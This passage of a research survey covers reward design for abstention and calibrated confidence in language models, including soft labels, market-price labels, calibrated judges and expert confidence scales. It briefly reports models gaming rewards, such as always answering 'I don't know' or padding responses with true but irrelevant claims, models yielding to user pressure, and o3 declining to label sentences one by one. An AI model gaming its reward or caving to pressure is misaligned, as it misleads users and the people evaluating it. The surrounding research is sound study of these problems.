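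Their proof requires that answering every question would score worse on average than abstaining. Jha and colleagues' results fit this condition. When abstaining earns 0, a model must be right 50% of the time for answering to break even. Granite was right on 46.8% of multiple-choice medical questions before training, and after training with that reward it abstained on 78% of them. With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, which raises the break-even point to 65%, it abstained on all of them. Qwen3-4B started at 67.5%, above both break-even points, and abstained on 16% of questions with a reward of 0 and 41% with a reward of 0.3. These figures are rough because the test set had only about 100 questions.

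Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, used a similar comparison to forecast whether training would collapse. They studied schemes that guarantee a reward for one response and reward another only if it passes a check, including a reward for abstaining on grade-school mathematics. No run collapsed if the average reward for an attempt exceeded the guaranteed reward at the start of training. For a model that is right 70% of the time, this means keeping the penalty for an error below 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Some runs that fell slightly short of this threshold also avoided collapse, because training raised the model's success rate before the model stopped making attempts.

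### KARL's remedy

Gao and colleagues varied the reward depending on whether the model answered a question correctly at least once in a group of responses. If it did, the question counted as solvable, so right answers earned +1, while wrong answers and abstentions earned −1. If it did not, abstentions earned +1 and wrong answers −1.

This reward alone made the model too cautious, so they split training into two stages. In the first, half the questions use the new reward and the other half give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In the 1-or-0 half, a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions has no effect on the model, because all its rewards are 0. The second stage uses the new reward for every question, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions. Using only the 1-or-0 reward in the first stage also failed, because the model stopped abstaining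 and the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

The table gives results on NaturalQuestions.

| Model | Training reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right or wrong only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthRL | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
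| Qwen2.5 7B | Right or wrong only | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthRL | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

KARL recovers many of the correct answers that TruthRL loses, but it also gives more wrong ones. Gao and colleagues report that KARL scores higher than TruthRL on all four of their question sets for both models, using a reliability score taken from earlier work. On accuracy minus errors, the measure Wei and colleagues used, KARL scores higher in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is Qwen on NaturalQuestions, where KARL scores 2.1 and TruthRL 6.8.

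Some of KARL's extra errors probably come from its definition of a solvable question. If a model gets a question right one time in ten, eight attempts will include at least one right answer 57% of the time. When they do, an abstention earns no more than an error, so the reward encourages the model to answer even when its chance of being right is well below TruthRL's 50%.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps TruthRL's reward but adjusts how strongly training reinforces abstentions, based on the share of attempts in the group that were right. The gains were small. In a single training run, TIAR beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 test sets on a measure of how well a model declines the questions it should and no others.

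### The case for keeping a two-valued reward

A developer may not need to teach a model to abstain. The developer can instead train it only to be right, then use a separate program to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct and withhold the doubtful ones. The threshold for withholding an answer can then be changed at any time, whereas a model trained to abstain has its caution built in. This training also can't lead the model to abstain on every question, because abstaining earns no more than an error.

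Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. They trained three models with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then fitted a small classifier to each model's internal activations to estimate whether an answer was right. For a fair comparison with TruthRL, they set the classifier's threshold so that both systems answered the same share of questions. The two-valued approach had an error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's on average and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. It also beat the method in *UCPO* (2026), which adjusts the abstention reward during training, by 9.4 points.

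They also examined where TruthRL's advantage over the original, untrained model comes from. The original model would have answered 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined incorrectly. The figure was 84.6% when they left the original model unchanged and withheld the answers on which its repeated samples disagreed most in meaning. TruthRL was therefore no better at choosing which questions to decline, and its advantage came from answering more questions correctly. The lead over TruthRL came mostly from one of the three models, Qwen3-8B. On the other two, TruthRL's error rate was 0.3 points lower on average.

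Another option is to keep two reward values but give the higher one for admitting uncertainty. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary retrieval-augmented reward. A program retrieves web documents related to the prompt, and a verifier model checks the whole response against them. The reward is 0 if any part of the response contradicts the documents and 1 otherwise. A response of "I don't know" earns 1 because it doesn't contradict them.

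They compared this with two graded rewards, which give partial credit for a response and are unrelated to graded labels. For one, a language model rated the response's quality from 0 to 10. The other, VeriScore, was the share of a response's factual claims that retrieved documents support. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The last column shows how often a judge model prefers its responses to a fixed set of alternatives, adjusted for length.

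| Training reward | Wrong claims in long responses | Wrong short answers | Judge's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Binary retrieval-augmented | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

Chen and colleagues argue that partial credit encourages models to exploit it. A model can raise its VeriScore by adding true but irrelevant statements, or by replacing useful details with safe generalities. With the binary reward, biographies shrank on average from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

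Making the reward binary was not enough by itself. When the researchers converted VeriScore to a binary reward by assigning 1 to any score above 0.5, response quality still fell. Much of the benefit seems to come from judging the response as a whole and penalizing any error in it.

A model could exploit the binary retrieval-augmented reward by answering "I don't know" to every question. That response always earns 1, the maximum, while an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 on average.

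The KL penalty is the main safeguard that Chen and colleagues describe. If two responses earn the same reward, the penalty favors the one that the starting model was more likely to give, which encourages a model that is confident in an answer to keep giving it. But the penalty is too small to outweigh the 0.2 points that a model with an 80% chance of being right would gain by abstaining. At the coefficient of 0.001 that they used for Qwen3-8B, a model that starts out abstaining 1% of the time would lose about 0.005 points by always abstaining.

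Other parts of the setup must therefore help. The starting model rarely abstained, and the researchers stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions, which are often about obscure facts, and on 27.5% of graduate-level science questions. When the researchers required it to answer every question, it was as accurate as before training, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a separate test of the KL penalty, though, a coefficient of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative responses, and the researchers had to raise it to 0.003 to prevent this.

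### "I don't know" and "the evidence is divided"

TruthRL specifies its labels, three outcomes and reward exactly, but it has no agreement threshold, no procedure for disputed questions and no rule for revising labels. The 50% threshold is about the model's chance of matching the reference answer, which may record only one side of a dispute.

Suppose the reference label for the claim that wine protects the heart is "false". "I don't know" earns 0. A response that accurately reports the conflict between the two kinds of study earns 0 if the verifier counts it as an abstention and −1 if it counts as a failed answer. Describing the evidence therefore never earns more than "I don't know", and a model that can guess the label correctly more than half the time earns more on average by answering "true" or "false".

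KARL could make this worse. If a model's sampled answers fall on both sides of a dispute, at least one will probably match the label. KARL then counts the question as solvable and gives abstaining a reward of −1.

The tests can have the same problem. Pan and colleagues used a benchmark that includes controversial questions and treats abstention as the right response to them, so a model can do well without explaining what people disagree about.

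The binary retrieval-augmented reward comes closer, because it needs no reference answer and can give a score of 1 to an accurate account of a dispute. But "I don't know" also gets a 1 and is safer, since each added claim could contradict a document. If the retrieved documents disagree, even an accurate summary may contradict one of them.

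## Annotator votes, market prices and calibrated judges as graded labels

RLCR and TruthRL change how a developer scores a response, but both still compare it with a single reference answer. A graded label replaces that answer with a probability, t.

Developers can get t from several places. They can ask a group of annotators and use the share who chose each answer. Annotators can vote on almost anything, but every vote costs money. Developers can also work out the probability that a market price implies, which is cheap but possible only for events that people trade on. Or they can have a judge model estimate the chance that an answer is right, and correct its estimates against a sample of marked answers. A judge can score any response, but its estimates may be badly off on material unlike the sample.

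### Scoring against 0.7 or against a random draw

Suppose t is 0.7. The verifier can store that number and penalize the model by the squared difference between 0.7 and the model's stated confidence. Or it can draw a new label each time the question comes up, with a 70% chance of a 1 and a 30% chance of a 0, and use the ordinary Brier score as the penalty.

| Stated confidence | Penalty against 0.7 | Penalty if the draw is 1 | Penalty if the draw is 0 | Average over draws |
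|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.09 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Both methods favor 70% on average, but random draws are noisier. A draw of 1 favors the highest available number and a draw of 0 favors the lowest, so no single draw favors 70%. The average penalties for 60% and 70% differ by only 0.01. It takes about 340 draws for that difference to reach twice its standard error, whereas one comparison using the stored label is enough to show it.

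Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove the same equivalence for the log score with any number of possible answers. Random draws leave the expected training objective unchanged but add variance to each update. The added variance at the model's output is 1 minus the sum of the squared vote shares. That is 0.42 for a 70–30 split, 0.5 for an even split between two answers, and 0 when everyone agrees.

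They tested both methods on CIFAR-10H, for which about 50 people sorted each of 10,000 small photographs into one of ten categories. An image classifier trained on the stored vote shares had an average log penalty of 0.510 against the human votes (lower is better), compared with 0.728 for one trained on majority labels. A classifier trained on a fresh draw for each pass through the data scored 0.505. The difference between 0.505 and 0.510 is not significant, so the noise from the random draws did no measurable harm over 200 passes.

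With five votes per image, random draws did slightly better than stored shares (0.560 against 0.586). Five votes give a rough estimate of what 50 people would say, and the advantage of random draws was larger on images where that estimate was further off. But each method had only five runs, and none of these comparisons is significant after correction for multiple testing.

The labels have to be freshly drawn, because the penalty rose from 0.503 to 0.669 when the researchers kept each drawn label for 50 passes. A developer who records one expert's verdict per question and trains on it repeatedly could have the same problem, because a large model can memorize individual labels instead of averaging over them.

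### The case for training on full vote shares

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that the full set of vote shares, called a soft label, is the correct training target when annotators have good reasons to disagree. A classifier already gives a probability for every option, so a label that puts 100% on the majority answer trains it to be more certain than the annotators were.

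Their paper, first circulated in 2025, compares soft labels with majority labels on three datasets: ChaosNLI, the sentence pairs with 100 judgments each; POPQUORN, with about seven politeness ratings for each of 3,700 texts; and 1,103 CIFAR-10H images chosen to cover the full range of disagreement. They trained a small classifier on top of a fixed, pretrained model.

Their main measure was KL divergence, the extra log penalty from using the model's probabilities in place of the annotators' vote shares. It is 0 when the two match.

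| Dataset | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H subset | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |
| ChaosNLI | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| POPQUORN | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |

The abstract reports an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but that figure is for the images alone. The other two reductions are 13% and 16%, and the average of the three is 20%.

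Singh and colleagues also tested whether the classifier was less certain on the items that divided people most. The correlation between the spread of its probabilities and the spread of the votes rose by 61% on average. On ChaosNLI it rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak.

Majority labels are an easy comparison to beat, because they make a classifier overconfident and there are much cheaper ways to correct that.

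### Cheaper ways to soften a label

Label smoothing needs no extra votes. It takes a fixed share of the probability from the chosen option and spreads it evenly over all the options. With three options and a share of 30%, every label becomes 80% for the chosen option and 10% for each of the others, whether the annotators were unanimous or almost evenly split.

In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) compared smoothing with soft labels on ChaosNLI, this time training the whole language classifier. The table divides the test pairs by how much the annotators disagreed. The last column shows the correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement.

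| Training label | KL, clearest third | KL, middle third | KL, most disputed third | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 | 0.49 |
| Smoothed by 30% | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.46 |
| Smoothed by 50% | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 | 0.45 |
| Soft label | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 | 0.64 |

Soft labels helped most on the disputed pairs. Heavy smoothing did even better on those pairs, but only by making the model's predictions far too uncertain on the clear ones. Over all pairs, the best level of smoothing reduced KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.175, a little over half the improvement from soft labels. Smoothing did not help the model distinguish disputed pairs from clear ones.

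The soft labels still performed better when Kohli trained on labels from 80 of the annotators and tested against those from the other 20, so the model had learned more than the habits of particular annotators.

The number of votes a developer needs depends on the purpose. Three votes per pair gave 81% of the improvement in KL divergence that 100 votes gave, but only 51% of the improvement in correlation. Twenty votes gave 94% and 89%. A few votes are enough to estimate how popular the leading answer is, but estimating how the remaining votes divide among the other answers takes more.

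Another low-effort option is to train on majority labels and correct the probabilities afterwards. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram. Five annotators had rated each comment, and all five chose the same severity (mild, moderate or severe) for only 4.1% of the comments.

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides all the model's output scores by one number. This makes every probability less extreme without changing which answer ranks first. When the researchers fitted that number using majority labels alone, the Brier score against the annotators' vote shares fell from 0.294 to 0.182. A 12-parameter correction fitted to the vote shares lowered it to 0.144. Training on the vote shares without a correction gave 0.155, and adding the 12-parameter correction lowered that to 0.137.

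Even a perfect model could not score 0 here, because five votes are only a sample of what people think. Bisharat and colleagues estimated the best possible score at 0.069. The table shows how much of the distance to the best possible score each method covered, on this dataset and two others.

| Dataset | Temperature scaling | Correction fitted to vote shares | Training on vote shares, then correcting |
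|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram comments, severity | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| EPIC, irony | 63% | 63% | 67% |
| ConvAbuse, severity of abuse | 27% | 22% | 32% |

In each case, temperature scaling gave most of the improvement that any method achieved, and training on the votes added only 3 to 5 percentage points to the better of the two simple corrections. The 12-parameter correction worked equally well when fitted to one vote per comment instead of five. With so few parameters, it can't memorize individual labels, so the noise averages out across the dataset.

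Temperature scaling helped much less in Kohli's experiment, reducing KL divergence only from 0.226 to 0.212. The model was already close to calibrated against the majority labels, so there was little overconfidence to remove.

No method in the Instagram study could pick out the disputed comments. Even the model trained on vote shares assigned higher uncertainty to a disputed comment than to a clear one only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One likely reason is that five votes are a poor measure of how disputed a comment is.

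A developer could also have a model estimate the vote shares. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) checked labels of this kind on Ambiguous-MNIST, a set of artificial images that blend two handwritten digits. An existing digit classifier produced the original labels. An average of six people labelled each image, and their majority answer differed from the original label about 33% of the time.

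Comparing the original labels with human soft labels would therefore mix two effects, because the soft labels both correct mistakes and record how the votes split. To separate these effects, Pavlovic and colleagues also trained three small networks on the new human majority labels. On images where people agreed, correcting the majority label raised accuracy by 9 to 15 percentage points, and using the full vote shares added another 4 to 7. On images where people disagreed, the correction raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 points, and the vote shares added 4 to 6.

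The vote shares also brought the networks' probabilities much closer to human judgment. On the disputed images, the KL divergence for one network was 1.61 with the model-made labels, 0.91 with human majority labels and 0.48 with human soft labels.

These results suggest that a developer who only needs a model's confidence to be right on average can probably use majority labels and a simple correction. Full vote shares are worth paying for when the model has to recognize which questions are disputed, though five votes per question may be too few for that purpose. All of this evidence comes from classifiers, and none of the experiments used vote shares as a reward for a language model.

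### Blending a market price with the outcome

A market price can provide a probability without a panel of annotators. In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) used share prices to help train a model to forecast whether announced mergers would go through.

When one company offers to buy another, the target's share price usually settles between the value of the offer and the price investors expect if the deal collapses. If the offer is worth $50 a share, and the shares trade at $46 but would fall to $30 without it, the implied probability that the deal closes or a higher bid replaces it is (46 − 30)/(50 − 30), or 80%.

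The researchers blended this probability with what eventually happened:

label for a bad outcome = α × (1 − market probability) + (1 − α) × outcome

The outcome is 1 if the deal collapsed without a higher bid and 0 otherwise. The weight α starts at 0.3 when the companies announce the deal and falls smoothly to 0 as the deal nears resolution. The market probability comes from seven days after the forecast date, which gives investors time to absorb the news.

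When the market probability of the deal closing is 80% on the day of the announcement, the label for a bad outcome is 0.76 (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) if the deal collapses and 0.06 (0.3 × 0.2) if it closes. Later, when α has fallen to 0.1, the same market probability gives labels of 0.92 and 0.02.

If a developer used these labels in a squared-gap reward, a weight of 0.3 on the market probability would cut the variance that comes from the outcome by about half, since 0.7² is 0.49. It would also bias forecasts somewhat towards the market. If the market probability is 10 points too high, the best forecast under the blended label is 3 points too high.

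Jajal and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate written reports containing the blended probabilities, rather than training it with a reward. A stronger model had written the reports knowing how each deal ended, but was instructed to use only evidence available on the forecast date.

They tested the model on 404 large deals announced from February 2025 onwards. About 84% of deals close, so they used a version of the Brier score that gives equal total weight to deals that close and deals that don't.

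| Forecast | Balanced Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o with blended labels | 0.151 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o with outcome labels only | 0.181 |
| Conventional statistical model with market data | 0.186 |
| Market probability, recalibrated | 0.199 |
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | 0.201 |

Removing the market price from the labels made the score 0.030 worse, entirely because of poorer calibration. The score's calibration error rose from 0.039 to 0.081, while the part that measures how well the forecasts separate good deals from bad ones improved slightly. Training on outcomes alone had made the model's forecasts too extreme. With the blended labels, the forecasts had a correlation of only 0.36 with market probabilities, so the model did not simply reproduce market prices.

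It is less clear that the improvement came from the market's information. The published ablations do not include a version that softens every outcome by a fixed amount, the comparison Kohli made for annotator votes. That softening alone might have removed much of the same overconfidence.

### When a price is better than an outcome

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the choice between prices and outcomes depends on how many similar events the training data contains.

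Suppose the true probability of an event is 70% and the market price implies 60%. The market's squared error is 0.01, while a single outcome, recorded as 0 or 1, has an expected squared error of 0.21 as an estimate of the true probability. Averaging the outcomes of N similar events reduces that error to 0.21/N, so the average becomes the better estimate after 21 events if the market price is 10 points too low every time. A developer may have data on that many similar mergers, but probably not on that many similar presidential elections.

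A model trained only on prices would also struggle to become more accurate than the market. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend combining prices with outcomes. They describe an earlier rule, from Halawi and colleagues (2024), that accepts any forecast within 15 percentage points of the market price in the direction of the outcome. If the market price is 60% and the event happens, any forecast from 60% to 75% counts as correct.

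Recorded outcomes can also be wrong. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note that the betting platform Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions mistakenly or controversially. They also cite an error rate of 1–5% in a dataset that used automated web searches to establish what happened.

If 5% of outcomes, chosen at random, are recorded incorrectly, an event that is certain to happen has a 95% chance of being recorded as a "yes". A proper scoring rule then gives the best expected score to a forecast of 95% for that event, and to a forecast of 68% for an event with a true probability of 70%.

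This affects every proper scoring rule, but the log score penalizes ignoring it much more heavily. Raising the forecast for the certain event from 95% to 99.9% increases the expected log penalty from 0.20 to 0.35, but the expected Brier score only from 0.0475 to 0.0499.

Paleka and colleagues calculate the effect for questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a forecaster who knows every true probability gets a better log score by never going below 9% or above 91%. This lowers the average penalty only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.545, but the incentive to hedge is strongest for forecasts that should be nearly certain. Training with the log score on labels that include some mistakes could therefore produce a model that hedges on settled questions.

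### A calibrated judge in place of the answer key

For questions with neither votes nor a market, a developer could use another model's estimate. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) built a judge from a language model with about 27 billion parameters. It reads a problem and a response and, without writing any text, outputs a probability that the final answer is correct.

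Language models often favor an option because of its position in a list, so the judge answers once with "correct" listed first and once with "incorrect" listed first, and the program averages the two probabilities. A two-parameter correction then adjusts the average to match a sample of marked answers. The model in training receives the corrected probability as its reward, so an answer with an 80% corrected probability of being right earns 0.8.

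The paper describes the judge as needing about a hundred labels, and its tests on fixed datasets support that. But for the reinforcement learning runs, Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated the judge on 1,024 marked answers that four other models had written to mathematics problems.

They used the reward to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on competition mathematics. The table shows its accuracy on 500 test problems. For the last column, they trained it only on 1,758 problems that it had solved at most three times in eight attempts.

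| Reward | Trained on the full set | Trained on hard problems only |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% | not tested |
| Judge using next-word probabilities, same base model and calibration method | 75.5% | not tested |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 74.1% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 75.3% |

On the full set, the judge matched the answer key, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from 1.75 points worse to 1.5 points better. The random reward produced almost no gain, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain the improvement. The judge's advantage over the other judge, whose probabilities came from the model's ordinary next-word predictions, was within the margin of error.

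On the hard problems, the model trained with the judge scored 1.2 points lower than the one trained with the answer key. With one run each, that difference isn't significant, but accuracy on the training problems was also lower (19.6% against 23.0% in the last ten steps). The judge had become overconfident, giving the model's answers an average 28% probability of being right when only 17% were. Its reward in this run also included partial credit for correct steps. Right answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than with the key, which gave 1 and 0.

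The judge's calibration on mixed problems did not carry over to a set where most answers were wrong. It also carried over poorly to programming, where only 74% of the answers the judge scored above 0.9 were right. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labels from the new material, which reduced the calibration error in programming from 0.142 to 0.090.

This remedy is harder to apply to disputed claims. Every problem in these experiments has a known answer, so the researchers could check how often the judge was right when it gave 80% confidence. If a developer calibrated a judge on majority verdicts about disputed claims, 80% confidence would mean an 80% chance of matching the majority.

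### A question that splits experts 55 to 45

The table sets out how completely these schemes specify a graded label.

| | Annotator votes (Singh and colleagues) | Market blend (Jajal and colleagues) | Calibrated judge (Agnihotri and Kapoor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the label | Annotators | Investors, then the outcome | A judge model corrected on 1,024 answers |
| Scale | Share of votes | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
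| Threshold for "settled" | None | None | None |
| Reward formula | Log score against vote shares, for a classifier | None; the model imitates written forecasts | The probability is the reward |
| Disputed items | Keep their vote shares | No separate treatment | No separate treatment |
| Revision of labels | None | Weight moves from price to outcome | None during training |

None of them handles a question separately when t is close to 50%. Suppose experts split 55 to 45 between answers X and Y, and the verifier draws its label in those proportions. Under RLCR, a response with an accurate confidence p earns p² on average, so "X, 55% confident" earns about 0.30 and "Y, 45% confident" earns about 0.20. Both confidence levels are accurate, but training makes X more common and Y less common.

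Storing the graded label doesn't help. If the developer puts 0.55 and 0.45 into the RLCR formula in place of 1 or 0, the two responses earn those same amounts, and the gap is still 0.10.

That gap can have a large effect, because the standard training method divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If four X responses earn 0.55 and four Y responses earn 0.45, each X response scores +1 after the division and each Y response scores -1. The scores would be the same if X had earned 1 and Y had earned 0.

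A model trained this way could give X to almost everyone who asks, adding that it was only 55% confident. That is better than claiming certainty, but few users would hear about Y. A response that described the split without choosing a side would match neither answer and earn 0.

The soft-label classifiers avoid this problem because they give a probability for every option at once, so 55–45 is the best possible output. A developer can get the same effect from a language model by naming the claim in the question and asking only for its probability, as in forecasting. The model then scores best by saying 55% when asked about X and 45% when asked about Y. The developer can also require a probability for each answer. But people often ask open questions, and rewarding the right percentages does not train a model to explain why the experts disagree.

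### What a vote share measures

A label of 0.55 can also mean different things depending on why people disagreed. In the digit images, a shape may look like both a 1 and a 7, so the picture lacks the evidence to decide. In ChaosNLI, people may read the same sentence differently. Ratings of politeness or of how severe an insult is depend partly on taste and experience.

The best response differs in each case, but the vote share is the same, so it cannot be used to choose among responses.

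The averaged label also doesn't show how sure each person was. It is 50–50 whether one annotator is certain that a digit is a 1 and another is certain that it is a 7, or both think it could be either. Pavlovic and colleagues let people answer "unsure" for each digit, which preserves this distinction in the raw data, but averaging removes it.

The share also depends on who votes. In EPIC, the irony dataset, men called 32% of the items ironic and women 30%, but the majority of men and the majority of women disagreed on 26% of the items. Bisharat and colleagues found that training on the combined votes made a model slightly better at predicting both groups, but it still predicted women's judgments worse than men's, by about the same amount as before. A model that gives one probability per item cannot match both groups when they disagree.

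For questions of taste, a developer can at least describe the vote share accurately as the opinion of a particular group. The vote share is much less useful as a label for a factual claim. If 55% of a general crowd believes that a daily glass of wine protects the heart, 0.55 is a good estimate of the belief's popularity, but it does not measure the strength of the evidence. Expert confidence scales are meant to measure that strength directly, by having people who have read the evidence rate how strongly it supports the claim.

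## Expert confidence levels as labels for scientific claims

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, attaches expert confidence levels to thousands of findings, and medicine has a similar system called GRADE. Either could supply graded labels, but no published method appears to reward a language model for matching them. Researchers have tested whether models can assign such levels, or trained models on related labels.

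### How the IPCC grades a finding

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules for assigning confidence levels to findings. Chapter authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Stronger evidence and agreement generally mean higher confidence, but there is no formula, and two findings with the same ratings can get different levels.

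Likelihood, which is separate from confidence, gives a probability range for an outcome, and authors use it only when they can quantify the uncertainty. "Likely" means 66–100%, "very likely" 90–100% and "about as likely as not" 33–66%. Confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically", so medium confidence doesn't mean a 50% chance. For example, a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and confidence in that figure can be very high.

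When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report their ratings for evidence and agreement instead of a confidence level. Readers can then tell a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence. A panel might report robust evidence but low agreement for the claim that wine protects the heart.

Authors must also explain each judgment in the chapter. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that authors write down their individual views before discussing them, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

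No other graded label in this survey comes with such detailed instructions for assigning it, but authors don't always apply them consistently. In *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood (2020) notes criticism that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear.

Assigning these labels also takes a lot of expert time. For one special report on cities, the IPCC (2025) selected nearly 100 authors from more than 50 countries, and their drafts go through several stages of review.

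Reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of a body of medical evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials usually starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias or inconsistent results, and can raise it if, for example, the effect is very large.

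### Whether models can assign the levels

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) collected 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's sixth assessment, hid the confidence levels and asked models to supply them. On 300 test sentences, the best model without web search, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the correct level out of four 48.7% of the time. Three non-experts averaged 36.2%. Web search raised Gemini's accuracy to 89.3%, but the reports are online, and the researchers did not test whether the model had found the original sentence with its level attached.

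They also trained a small classifier on the remaining sentences, and it reached 53.7%. The IPCC levels served as labels for supervised training rather than as a reward, but the result shows that a model can learn something from them, possibly the panel's style. When OpenAI's o3 declined to label the sentences one by one, it wrote a short program that chose a level from words such as "suggest" and "very likely", and the program was right 40.7% of the time.

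The results in medicine are harder to interpret. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) reports that 22 open models had a median accuracy of 22.2% when grading medical claims on a four-level scale, no better than random guessing. But only 741 of the 20,611 graded claims in the dataset came from expert panels or a list of overturned medical practices. The other grades came from an automated score of trial quality, divided into bands relative to the other trials in the dataset, and a model could not work out those bands from the claim alone.

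Models can misjudge the strength of evidence even when they are given the underlying studies. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and Sun (2025) gave 24 models the same studies that clinical experts had reviewed. Most of the models' responses were overconfident, and none of the models was skeptical enough of low-quality findings.

### Evidence under user pressure

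*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, March 2026) tests whether evidence helps a model keep to the confidence level experts gave a claim when a user disputes that level. It uses 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, a government report that rates confidence as low, medium, high or very high.

Nineteen open models with up to 32 billion parameters assigned a probability to each confidence level. The prompt contained the claim alone, then added a summary of the evidence, then the research gaps, and finally the report authors' explanation of their confidence. With each version, the user was neutral, disagreed directly, expressed doubt or cited other researchers, which made 16 conditions. A user who disagreed always argued for an extreme level, "low" if the right level was high or very high, and "very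 high" if it was medium or low.

Accuracy treats all wrong levels alike, so Koneru and colleagues also used the ranked probability score, which penalizes a model more for missing by two levels than by one. For each of the three boundaries between the four levels, the researchers take the probability the model gives to levels above it, subtract 1 if the right level is above it or 0 if not, and square the result. The score is the sum of the three squares, and lower is better. If the right level is "high", a model that puts all its probability on "medium" scores 1, and one that puts it all on "low" scores 2. An even split between "high" and "medium" scores 0.25.

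With a neutral user, more information usually improved both measures. The table shows accuracy when the user cited other researchers.

| Model | Claim only | Evidence added | Research gaps added | Authors' explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |

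Evidence partly protected Mistral and Qwen from giving in, but it made Gemma and Llama more likely to give in, especially when it included research gaps. Koneru and colleagues suggest that listing uncertainties without the experts' overall judgment leaves more room for the user's interpretation.

All four models did best with the authors' explanation, but that text uses the report's standard terms for the authors' confidence, so it largely reveals the answer. The models were still wrong 41% to 53% of the time.

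Some of this may be instruction-following, because each challenge ended with "rate it accordingly". Accuracy was also low without pressure. Mistral scored 52.9% when given only the claim, slightly less than if it had always answered "high", which was the experts' rating for 53.9% of the claims.

### Biological evidence, one result at a time

EDB-Bio, a benchmark from October 2026, uses experimental results as labels instead of expert confidence levels (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*). For each question, the model estimates the probability that the hidden result of a real experiment supports a hypothesis, such as that a drug raises the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant. In one set of tests, it gives a new probability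 as each result is added.

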